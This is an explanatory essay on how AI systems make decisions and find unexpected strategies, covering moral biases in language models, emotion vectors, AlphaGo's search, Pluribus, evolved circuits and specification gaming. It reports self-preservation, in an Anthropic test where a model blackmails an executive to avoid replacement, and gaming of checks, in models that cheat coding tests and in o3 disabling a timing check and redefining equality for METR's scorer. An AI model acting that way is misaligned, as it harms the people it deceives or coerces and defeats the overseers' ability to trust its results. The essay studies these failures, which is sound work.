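*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with samples of people and found that the models had a stronger omission bias, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing over acting, even where acting would do more good. This is the opposite of what might be expected if the models lacked emotion in the way that patients with ventromedial damage do, since those patients more readily approve of harming one person to save several. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip if the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. The researchers compared models with and without the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and traced both biases to that training.

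The omission bias is an exaggerated human tendency, but the preference for "no" does not seem to be human. Both can look like caution. A model that answers "no" when asked whether to push a man off a bridge may seem to share our horror at the idea, but it might also answer "no" when asked whether to leave him alone.

Chatbots' moral judgements can also differ from people's in how many factors they weigh. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes research at Penn State University in which Hadi Hosseini and colleagues asked chatbots which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits, and the researchers already had hundreds of people's answers to the same questions. People weighed several traits together, while the chatbots tended to focus mainly on one, such as drinking. When given the option of flipping a coin, people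 often took it, but the chatbots almost never did.

When two patients have equally good claims, a chatbot that always prefers the lighter drinker turns down the same one every time, whereas a coin flip would give each a chance. Consistency, which was supposed to be a benefit of deciding without emotion, is a drawback here. A single doctor with a fixed preference does limited damage because other doctors will have different preferences, but if many hospitals relied on the same model, the same patients would be turned down at all of them. Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid being responsible for the decision, so their indecision may not always reflect good judgment. But choosing the coin does show others that the decision is close, which the chatbots' answers did not.

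Models also differ in how much risk they take. The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* describes a study in which Eric Jing Du and colleagues had models choose a route for a drone in a windy, crowded city, put together an investment portfolio, and assess patients for treatment. A model that took large risks in one task tended to take them in the others. The models' attitudes to risk also changed noticeably after training on human feedback, and because each company does this training differently, their models end up with different attitudes.

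Du also found that models gave very similar assessments of the same patient over hundreds of repetitions, with their memory of earlier rounds erased. He takes this as a sign that they are more than simple probability machines. This is weak evidence, because the model had not changed between repetitions and most programs would be expected to answer identical questions similarly. The similarity across three very different tasks is more informative, because it suggests that a user could learn something about a model's behaviour in one setting from its behaviour in another, if anyone measured it. At present a buyer may wrongly assume that a well-known company's model is cautious, which matters a great deal for military uses. Researchers have already put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises.

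### Punishing unfairness

People will often give up something of their own to punish someone who has cheated a stranger, and psychologists attribute much of this to anger. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. In their game, one player divides 30 points between themselves and another player. An observer with 10 points can then spend up to 9 of them to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The study compared 1,159 people with 4,068 agents, created by giving four models different personas.

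People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. They punished much more once the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, but greater unfairness after that made little difference. Cost also affected their choices less. In a statistical breakdown of what predicted each choice, cost accounted for 31% of the total for people and 11–28% for the models. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when punishment cost more.

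Liu and colleagues conclude that the models put emotion ahead of cost. Before deciding, each participant rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how strongly. In the two models that write out their reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the pleasantness rating was the best predictor of punishment and accounted for over 40% of the total, compared with 21% for people. A second experiment, in which some participants gave no ratings, found that having to report a feeling made both people and models punish more.

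There are two simpler possible explanations. First, points are probably worth nothing to a program, so it loses nothing by spending them. Second, a model's rating becomes part of the text it continues from, so after writing that it feels terrible about a 16–14 split, it is likely to write a decision that fits. The experiment shows that emotional language changes what models choose, but not that anything inside them works like an emotion. The effect still matters because users often write to models in emotional language.

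### Functional emotions

To find that out, researchers have to change something inside the model and leave the text alone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. It had four stages:

1. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one.
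2. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded the activity of its artificial neurons, and picked out the pattern characteristic of each emotion. They call these patterns emotion vectors.
3. They checked the patterns on other text. For example, a user says that they have taken a dose of a painkiller and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose in the message to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, although only a number had changed.
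4. They strengthened or weakened a pattern artificially while the model worked, a technique called steering, and observed what it did.

Steering changed the model's preferences. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose the activity that more strongly activated its patterns for pleasant emotions, and strengthening such a pattern while it read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. This resembles Damasio's somatic markers, except that no body is involved. But the model was given its options, as players are in the Iowa card game, so the experiment does not show that these patterns stop options from coming up.

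Steering also affected misconduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening the "desperate" pattern while suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. The 22% comes from an early version of the model that Anthropic never released, and Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way.

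In another test, the model had to write programs to requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It sometimes cheated by writing code that passed the tests by exploiting a quirk in them but would not work in general. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical, so anyone judging the model's state from it would have missed the cause of the cheating.

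These results only partly support the claim that emotion restrains people and that machines without it will lack restraint. When the researchers weakened the "nervous" pattern, blackmail became more common, which suggests that nervousness may have been restraining the model. But desperation made blackmail and cheating more likely, so the model might have behaved better without that pattern. Moderate anger also made blackmail more likely, while strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which was destructive but left it with nothing to threaten. People with ventromedial damage show a similar mixture, because they lose much of their guilt and compassion but keep their anger. In both cases, which emotions are present and how strong they are seems to matter more than whether there are any.

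Nobody has removed all such patterns from a model to see what remains. Strengthening "calm" doesn't do this, because calm is itself one of the 171. Steering can also push a pattern well beyond its normal strength, so these experiments show what the patterns can do, but not how much they contribute in normal use. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and likewise found that an emotion's effect did not simply grow as the emotion was strengthened. Some emotional settings improved the model's performance and made it safer.

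### Are these really emotions?

Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" and does not claim that the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object that the patterns do too little. Their objection does not depend on the model's lack of a body or its possible lack of feelings. They argue that human emotions help a person interpret a situation and then reorganise the whole system in response. When a person is frightened, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body prepares to act, and these changes last until the danger is over. In the model, they see only a representation that affects the next words, as any other feature of the context would. They add that brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, so one fixed pattern per emotion looks more like knowledge of what the word means than like an emotion.

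The warning about signatures is fair, but the signatures may partly result from the method. Researchers who look for one pattern per word will tend to find one, however much the model's states vary from case to case. The claim that nothing in the model is reorganised goes further than the evidence. What this kind of network attends to in the text depends on its current internal activity, so steering could in principle narrow its attention. Researchers would have to measure this to know whether it does.

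Their argument about duration is stronger. Anthropic reports that the patterns mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to write. While the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's own when the story ends. A person's fear does not usually switch off while they write a paragraph. Simon's proposal that emotion interrupts what someone is doing would also require a state that can take over from the current task and persist. But the dispute matters less than it seems for judging whether a model might blackmail someone, because an internal pattern that raises the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% is important whatever it is called.

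Text alone seems less effective at producing such states, at least in small models. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four open models imagine a scene that would make a person happy, sad, angry or anxious, then play the Iowa Gambling Task. A happy mood brings people faster gains early in the game, but induced emotion had no significant effect on the models on average. Anger did have an effect in a few combinations of model and program design. In one, the model settled on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier than usual, and in another it settled later.

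The same models also learned to prefer the good decks without any induced emotion, and those that kept written notes on their strategy improved at roughly the pace of healthy people. The patients with ventromedial damage never learned to prefer those decks. The models may have functional emotions that act as somatic markers. More likely, they do not need such markers here, because every prompt includes a record of previous wins and losses that they can use instead of a gut feeling about each deck.

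### Different, but not free of bias

The second step of the argument, that some AI systems lack human biases and feelings, therefore holds for self-play programs but not for language models. Language models do have biases, though these differ from people's. Anchoring largely survives training, but the models are more reluctant to act than people are and have a preference for "no" that people lack. They also have internal patterns named after human emotions, some of which make misconduct more likely and some less likely.

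Because language models have biases, people have to check them for irrational shifts as well as for strange but well-calculated plans. Kraishan argues that a list of human biases is the wrong checklist for these systems, because a reviewer who asks whether a model falls for framing as people do may find that it doesn't and miss an equally large error in the other direction. This advice is sound even if the reversals turn out to be a matter of arithmetic, since no checklist written for human decision-makers would include testing whether the answer changes when "no" means the opposite.

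The biases of language models are another reason to doubt that freedom from bias produces unfamiliar strategies. If a biased model comes up with such a strategy, the cause must be how the system searches and what its training rewards.

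## How do AI systems find strategies that people do not anticipate?

Most systems that find unfamiliar strategies work much as Eurisko did, by proposing options, testing them and building on the best. The best-documented modern example is AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other.

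No program can try every possibility in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. Like people, AlphaGo has to ignore almost all of them, so its play depends on how it selects the few it examines.

### How the search works

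AlphaGo chooses a move as follows:

1. A neural network gives every legal move a probability, called its prior. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what a strong human player would do next, and it was right 57% of the time.
2. The program simulates possible continuations. At each turn in a simulation it follows the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
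3. It estimates who is winning there. One estimate comes from a second neural network, and the other from playing the game out very quickly to the end. AlphaGo averages the two.
4. It uses this estimate to update the average value of every move that led to the position.
5. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most often.

The score in step 2 decides which moves get examined. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the exact rule for AlphaGo Zero, a later version:

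score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and it starts at 0. P is the prior, n is the number of visits to this move, N is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high prior but few visits. It shrinks each time the program visits the move.

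Suppose there are only two moves, a familiar move A with a prior of 0.9999 and a strange move B with a prior of 0.0001. Let c be 1. The first 400 simulations have all gone to A, and looking further ahead has just reduced A's average value to −0.05.

| Move | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 0.9999 × 20 / 401 = 0.0499 | −0.0001 |
| B | 0 | 0.0001 × 20 / 1 = 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

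The next simulation therefore tries B. Suppose the resulting position looks good, with a value of +0.30. B's bonus halves to 0.001, but its score is now 0.301, far above A's. If B's average value stays near 0.30, it will get all of the remaining simulations. After 1,600 simulations, B has 1,200 visits and A has 400, so the program plays B.

B got its first visit only because A looked slightly bad. If A's average had been +0.10, B would have waited more than a million simulations. AlphaGo Zero reduces this problem during training by mixing random noise into the priors at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. If the noise for B happened to be 0.04, B's prior would rise to about 0.01, and its first visit would come after about 260 simulations. The program can therefore occasionally test moves that it has learned to rate poorly.

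In AlphaGo Zero, the search also retrains the network. The program plays whole games against itself, recording what share of the visits each move received (π) and who won (z, which is +1 or −1). A single network produces both the priors (p) and a prediction of the result (v), and training adjusts it to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that discourages extreme settings. The first part penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises priors that differ from the search's conclusions. In the example, B received 75% of the visits, so training would push its prior from 0.0001 towards 0.75, and in later games the program would consider it early. Repeated millions of times, this turns discoveries into something like habits.

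### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Strong players usually made this kind of move closer to the edge, because playing it on the fifth line lets the opponent secure a lot of territory. Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

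Google, DeepMind's owner, said after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. AlphaGo could make this estimate because it had learned to predict human moves. The move is famous because it was good as well as unlikely. Rare moves are not remarkable in themselves. If 200 of the 250 legal moves each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, people would play one of them on 2% of turns, or about three times in a 150-move game, and most of these would be blunders.

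The version of AlphaGo that played Lee took its first suggestions from a network trained on human games, so it gave a low prior to moves that people tend to avoid. Its search chose move 37 anyway. In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low prior, as move B does in the example. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, explained the move differently. In a comment reproduced by Google Arts & Culture, he says that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", which doesn't fit a version that learned from human games.

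AlphaGo played better when its search used move suggestions from a network trained to imitate people than when it used those of a stronger network. DeepMind had improved the stronger network through self-play, and it beat the human-imitating one in more than 80% of their games. Silver and colleagues suggest that the human-imitating network was more useful in the search because people consider a variety of good moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one.

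People can find such moves too. Lee won the fourth game with a move, number 78, that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000.

### Learning without human games

DeepMind then removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play with only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. The new program also had a better network design, so the score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human examples. A closer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same design and learning method but started from human games and had some features designed by hand. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

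The team also trained a network of the same design only to imitate experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that the self-taught program may have learned a qualitatively different way of playing. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, like a beginner. It later rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played new variations on them more often. But it took a long time to learn "ladders", a capturing sequence that people learn early.

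AlphaZero, the next version, used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it learned chess in nine hours, from 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that judged positions by rules people had written and refined. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to far fewer moves.

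During training, AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings and played each of them frequently. At least in chess, then, people had already found much of what works, despite their preconceptions. AlphaZero added new ideas to this knowledge, and researchers have since taught some of them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's treatment of the king is a small test of how fear affects chess decisions. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that people move the king to safety partly to reduce the stress of the game. AlphaZero feels no stress, yet it castled (the usual way of protecting the king) in nine of the ten games against Stockfish that DeepMind published with the results. A safe king helps a player win whether or not the player is nervous. In the other game, AlphaZero left its king in the centre, moved it up to the third row by move 17 with both queens still on the board,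 and won. People might well have rejected that plan on instinct, though ten selected games can't show how often AlphaZero chose such plans.

### Poker

In poker, unlike Go and chess, players hide their cards, so a good player has to be hard to read. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus started with random play and learned its basic strategy by playing against itself, without using any human games. This took eight days and an estimated $144 of computing.

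Pluribus learned by keeping a running total called counterfactual regret. After each simulated hand, the program calculates how much better or worse it would have done with each action it did not take, and adds the difference to that action's total. Suppose it folds and gets nothing, when calling would have won $60 and raising would have lost $40. Calling now has a regret of +60 and raising has −40. The next time the same situation arises, it calls and wins $30, when raising would have won $130 and folding would have won nothing. That adds 100 to raising and subtracts 30 from folding. Calling and raising now both have a regret of +60, so under a simple version of the rule, the program would choose each half the time, which makes its play hard for opponents to predict.

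According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, the poker AI Pluribus used "donk betting" much more often than professionals, who usually consider it a mistake. Donk betting means ending one round by matching a bet and then opening the next round with a bet of one's own. Carnegie Mellon University, where the research began, says most people avoid this because it looks weak.

Pluribus clearly won overall. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that when a professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, Pluribus won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets). That doesn't prove each donk bet was sound, since a winning strategy can contain weak parts.

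Pluribus's lack of habit best explains its donk bets, which human players avoid because they have been advised to. The program learned when to use them through search. Fear may affect how people play for large sums, but the results do not depend on it. Pluribus was also better at carrying out a plan that people already understood. Elias, one of its professional opponents, says in Smithsonian Magazine that people also try to vary their play at random, but that most can't do it consistently.

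Pluribus also considered only some of its options. Its designers limited it to between one and fourteen bet sizes at a time. In 95% of training rounds, it skipped actions that had done very badly in earlier rounds. This resembles how Damasio thinks feelings remove options, except that Pluribus rechecked those actions in the other 5% of rounds, while a person who has come to dread an option may never try it again.

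### An evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described a circuit that a search program had designed on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which can be rewired by loading a new configuration. Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He gave the program 100 cells in a corner of the chip and no clock, the regular signal that engineers normally use to coordinate the timing of a digital circuit.

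The program began with 50 random configurations. It loaded each onto the chip, played the tones and measured how clearly the output differed between them. It then combined the better circuits and made random changes to produce the next generation. After a few thousand generations, it had a circuit that worked.

Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary, but the circuit performed worse when he disabled a few that had no wired path to the output. These cells presumably affected the others physically, for example through interference or the power supply. The circuit also worked less well when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, because it depended on small physical peculiarities that engineers normally design around so that every chip of a given type behaves alike.

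Search produced this result, and fear played no part in it. Without engineering habits to restrict it, the search could use any behavior of the chip. Thompson's program also tested its designs on a physical object, so it could use properties that nobody had described to it. Lenat had observed that a discovery program cannot get outside its simulation, and a simulator of ideal digital parts would have had no interference to exploit.

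### A fearless pilot?

The AlphaDogfight Trials are the best candidate for a case in which an AI benefited from having no fear. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held them in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters and fought at close range with guns. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, had learned through trial and error in simulated fights. It then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

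The program often flew straight at its opponent and fired as they approached each other. Air Force training rules forbid pilots from making these head-on gun attacks on each other, because a small error can cause a collision. The program could also aim more precisely than a person, and it received exact information about the other aircraft's position, which a real pilot would not have.

The program's lack of human habits explains its win better than its lack of fear. The human pilot was also in a simulator and in no danger, but he had habits from years of training under rules that assume a collision kills people. When he changed his tactics in the last fight, he survived longer. The scoring also explains a good deal, because a simulated collision had such minor consequences compared with a real one. A person with normal fears might have learned to attack head-on after enough practice in the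 same simulator.

Fear probably matters earlier, as one reason people wrote the training rules. People turn some of their fears into rules and habits, which restrain them even when they are calm. A program that learns only from scores gets neither the fears nor the rules unless someone includes them.

### A discovery in mathematics

Such a search can also use a language model trained on human writing. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs. Automatic tests score the results, and the system makes further changes to the best programs. AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers used throughout computing.

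The textbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers. It was the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's count among methods that people can nest to multiply larger matrices. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the algebra. Other researchers soon found a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

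Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's "own Move 37 moment". The comparison comes from the head of the company, but it is fair to the method. As with move 37, a network that had learned from people suggested options, and testing identified one that people had missed. Testing was easy here because an answer is either right or wrong, and the goal was to use as few multiplications as possible.

### Why people can't predict the moves

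People failed to predict these discoveries partly because nobody had looked in the right place. Another, more general obstacle is known as Vinge's principle, after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge recalled that an editor rejected his story about a person with artificially enhanced intelligence, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, explains why people can't predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves, even though they knew exactly how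 it chose between them.

Vinge's Principle rules out predicting a stronger player by any method easier than doing the equivalent work. One reader objected, in a comment on Arbital's page about the principle, that someone could predict every Deep Blue move by working through its calculations by hand. This is true, but a person who did so would be doing the equivalent work, and could also play like Deep Blue.

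Weaker players can still predict many of a stronger player's moves. AlphaGo's first network predicted 57% of expert moves, although it did not play as well as the best experts. Even a weak chess player can see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. But the moves that weaker players fail to predict are often the ones that give the stronger player an advantage, so a high rate of correct predictions can be misleading.

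A spectator who understands none of a Go program's moves can still predict with high confidence that it will win. The difference between two programs' numerical ratings gives the chance that each will beat the other. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 after 40 days of training, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. By the usual formula, AlphaGo Zero should lose about one game in 4,000 against that version. Such ratings are reliable only against the kind of opponents used to calculate them, since people have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering games into positions that the programs evaluate incorrectly.

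People who build AI systems therefore have to approve a system without knowing exactly what it will do. Arbital applies this to programs that design their own successors. A program would gain little from building a successor whose future actions it could list in full, so it has to judge the design by more general properties. People who release a system more capable than themselves face the same problem, and knowing who will win helps little when the task has no agreed score.

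### When the options can be contained

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't think of all its possible strategies or predict precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting and the observer. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but the novice can be sure that it won't knock the board over.

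Yudkowsky's article allows that a system less capable than people overall could still find strategies they do not anticipate, by searching a part of the space that they find difficult. Thompson's program is a good example. It contained no knowledge of electronics, and any engineer could have outperformed it at almost everything, but no engineer would have predicted the circuit it produced.

One objection is that rules and physical limits restrict what any system can do, however clever it is. In noughts and crosses, players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a careful person can guarantee at least a draw against any opponent. Chess is far too large to search completely, but nobody can checkmate with a lone king, and computers have worked out the best move in every position with six or fewer pieces.

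*Rich domain*, a companion article, accepts this and calls a setting rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it thoroughly enough to find all the best strategies and its known workings don't let them easily prove that something is impossible. A setting can therefore be enormous without being rich in every respect. For example, someone may be able to prove that a program can't win without being able to predict its next move.

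Such limits apply only to the game as written. A person playing chess in a real room could also distract or bribe the opponent, or swap pieces when nobody was looking. *Rich domain* therefore treats even real-world noughts and crosses as a richer setting than formal Go, and recommends flagging every safety argument that assumes a system has few options. The advice is sensible but can be taken too far. AlphaZero could only choose legal moves, and the program that ran the game rejected everything else. It would have needed some other way to affect the world before it could distract or bribe an opponent.

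People with an incomplete knowledge of physics can also misjudge what is physically possible. *Strong uncontainability* describes strategies that an observer could not recognise as solutions even after being shown them, and uses modern technology as an example. Someone in the tenth century might have thought it impossible to cool a room in summer without ice or a breeze. The laws of physics were the same then, but nobody knew how to use them to build a refrigerator.

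Engineers would have been right to assume that Thompson's circuit couldn't run without power, but wrong to assume that its unconnected cells couldn't affect the output. The second assumption is a simplification that holds only for ordinary designs.

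## When does an effective but unfamiliar strategy become a failure?

An unfamiliar strategy becomes a failure when it scores well but defeats the purpose of the people who set the score. Thompson's circuit did everything his experiment required, so its strange design did no harm. But the design would have failed a manufacturer who wanted to copy it onto thousands of chips, because it depended on the peculiarities of one corner of one chip. Move 37 was just as surprising, but it wasn't a failure, because the purpose of a Go match is to win within the rules.

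*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly but that the system's developers or users did not intend. This definition is hard to apply to unfamiliar strategies, because people have no intentions about options they have never thought of. A practical test is whether they would object once they understood what the system had done, though they may still disagree with each other. The Traveller organisers let Lenat's win stand, but they changed the rules within a year.

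### Limits that nobody states

Instructions between people work because both sides share limits that neither mentions. A manager who asks employees to cut a project's costs by Friday does not add that they may not forge invoices. Most employees would never consider forgery, and the few who did would know the manager hadn't meant to allow it.

In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that careful wording cannot make up for a listener who lacks these limits, because people never describe every option, exception and condition, even to themselves. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he could not eat. An exception for food is easy to add afterwards, but the next wish will have a different gap.

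Experts also have limits of this kind, and often notice them only when something crosses one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers who, like Thompson, breed designs or programs by random change and selection. In one, a search for a better lens system produced a design that beat the best published ones by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The requirements had no maximum thickness, presumably because no lens designer would have needed one.

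Schneier compares such systems with the Volkswagen engineers who programmed cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. The engineers knew they were cheating, but Schneier argues that an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without knowing that it was cheating. This is true of a program that evolves lens designs, but less obviously true of a language model, because its training text contains many descriptions of cheating and of why people object to it.

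### Why more search makes a score less reliable

A score can be a reasonable guide when people choose between a few options and a poor one when a machine chooses between thousands. A simple model shows why. Suppose that each option has a true value, meaning how good it really is, and that the score measures this imperfectly:

proxy score = true value + error

Suppose the true value and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An option picked at random is then worth 0 on average. The system examines *n* options and chooses the one with the highest proxy score.

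The variances of independent quantities add, so the proxy score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 options has a proxy score of about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5 on average. Since true value and error have equal variance, each contributes half of that score on average, and the option's true value is about 1.8. For 10,000 options, the highest standard draw averages about 3.85, which gives a proxy score of 5.4 and a true value of 2.7.

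Longer searches still help in this model, because the true value keeps rising. But the overestimate also rises, from 1.8 to 2.7, so anyone who takes the score at face value is misled more after a longer search.

The result is much worse if a few errors are enormous. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one option in 1,000 exploits a bug in the scoring, and these bugs add anywhere from ten points to many thousands. The other options are as before.

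| Options examined | Winner's proxy score, no bugs | Winner's true value, no bugs | Winner's true value, rare bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 0 |

With 100 options, there is a 90% chance that none exploits a bug, so the winner's average true value falls only slightly. With 10,000, about ten do, and the one with the largest bug nearly always wins. The size of a bug is unrelated to how good the option is, so the winner has a very high score but is worth no more, on average, than an option picked at random.

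A person who used the same score to choose among 10 or 100 options would probably never encounter a bug and would have good reason to trust the score. People design most scores for this kind of use.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to real systems. First, the model assumes that true values have thin tails. If a few options were enormously good and the errors were modest, a long search would mostly find the good options. AlphaEvolve's search for multiplication methods had no errors to find because its score measured exactly what its users wanted. Second, the model assumes that errors are independent of value. If the worst options have the largest errors, a long search can select an option much worse than average.

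### Two evolved cheats

An aircraft-landing program in Lehman and colleagues' collection did this. In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls how hard the brakes press on the drums. Designs scored well if they put little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

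The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and anything larger rolled over to zero. The winning programs applied such a huge braking force that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A catastrophic landing could therefore get the same score as a very gentle one, and it was far easier for the search to find.

Peter Krcah's jumping creatures show how hard it can be to repair a score. He bred simulated animals made of blocks and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the winners were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground. Either score would have worked well for comparing athletes, but some of the new winners scored nearly ten times as well by toppling over. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and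 they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

Krcah could see what was wrong just by watching the creatures, and Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good. Many of the other researchers also solved the problem by correcting the score, but one group of physicists gave up after the search twice found impossible arrangements of carbon atoms that their energy model rated highly. The stories are weak evidence of how often this happens, since Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. But they think a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common way such programs surprise people.

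### Language models that cheat on tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour in models that can explain what they are doing wrong. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks in programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The scoring software had already worked out the correct answer for comparison. o3's program found that answer and returned it, and disabled part of the timing check so that it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 changed what "equal" meant so that the scoring software would accept any answer.

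METR found such cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI-research tasks, and on one of these o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on the AI-research tasks because the model could read all of their scoring code, though those tasks may also have been harder.

When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast calculation followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so METR cannot treat every case as knowing misconduct. METR also tried adding instructions to one of the research tasks, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

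| Instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None added | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
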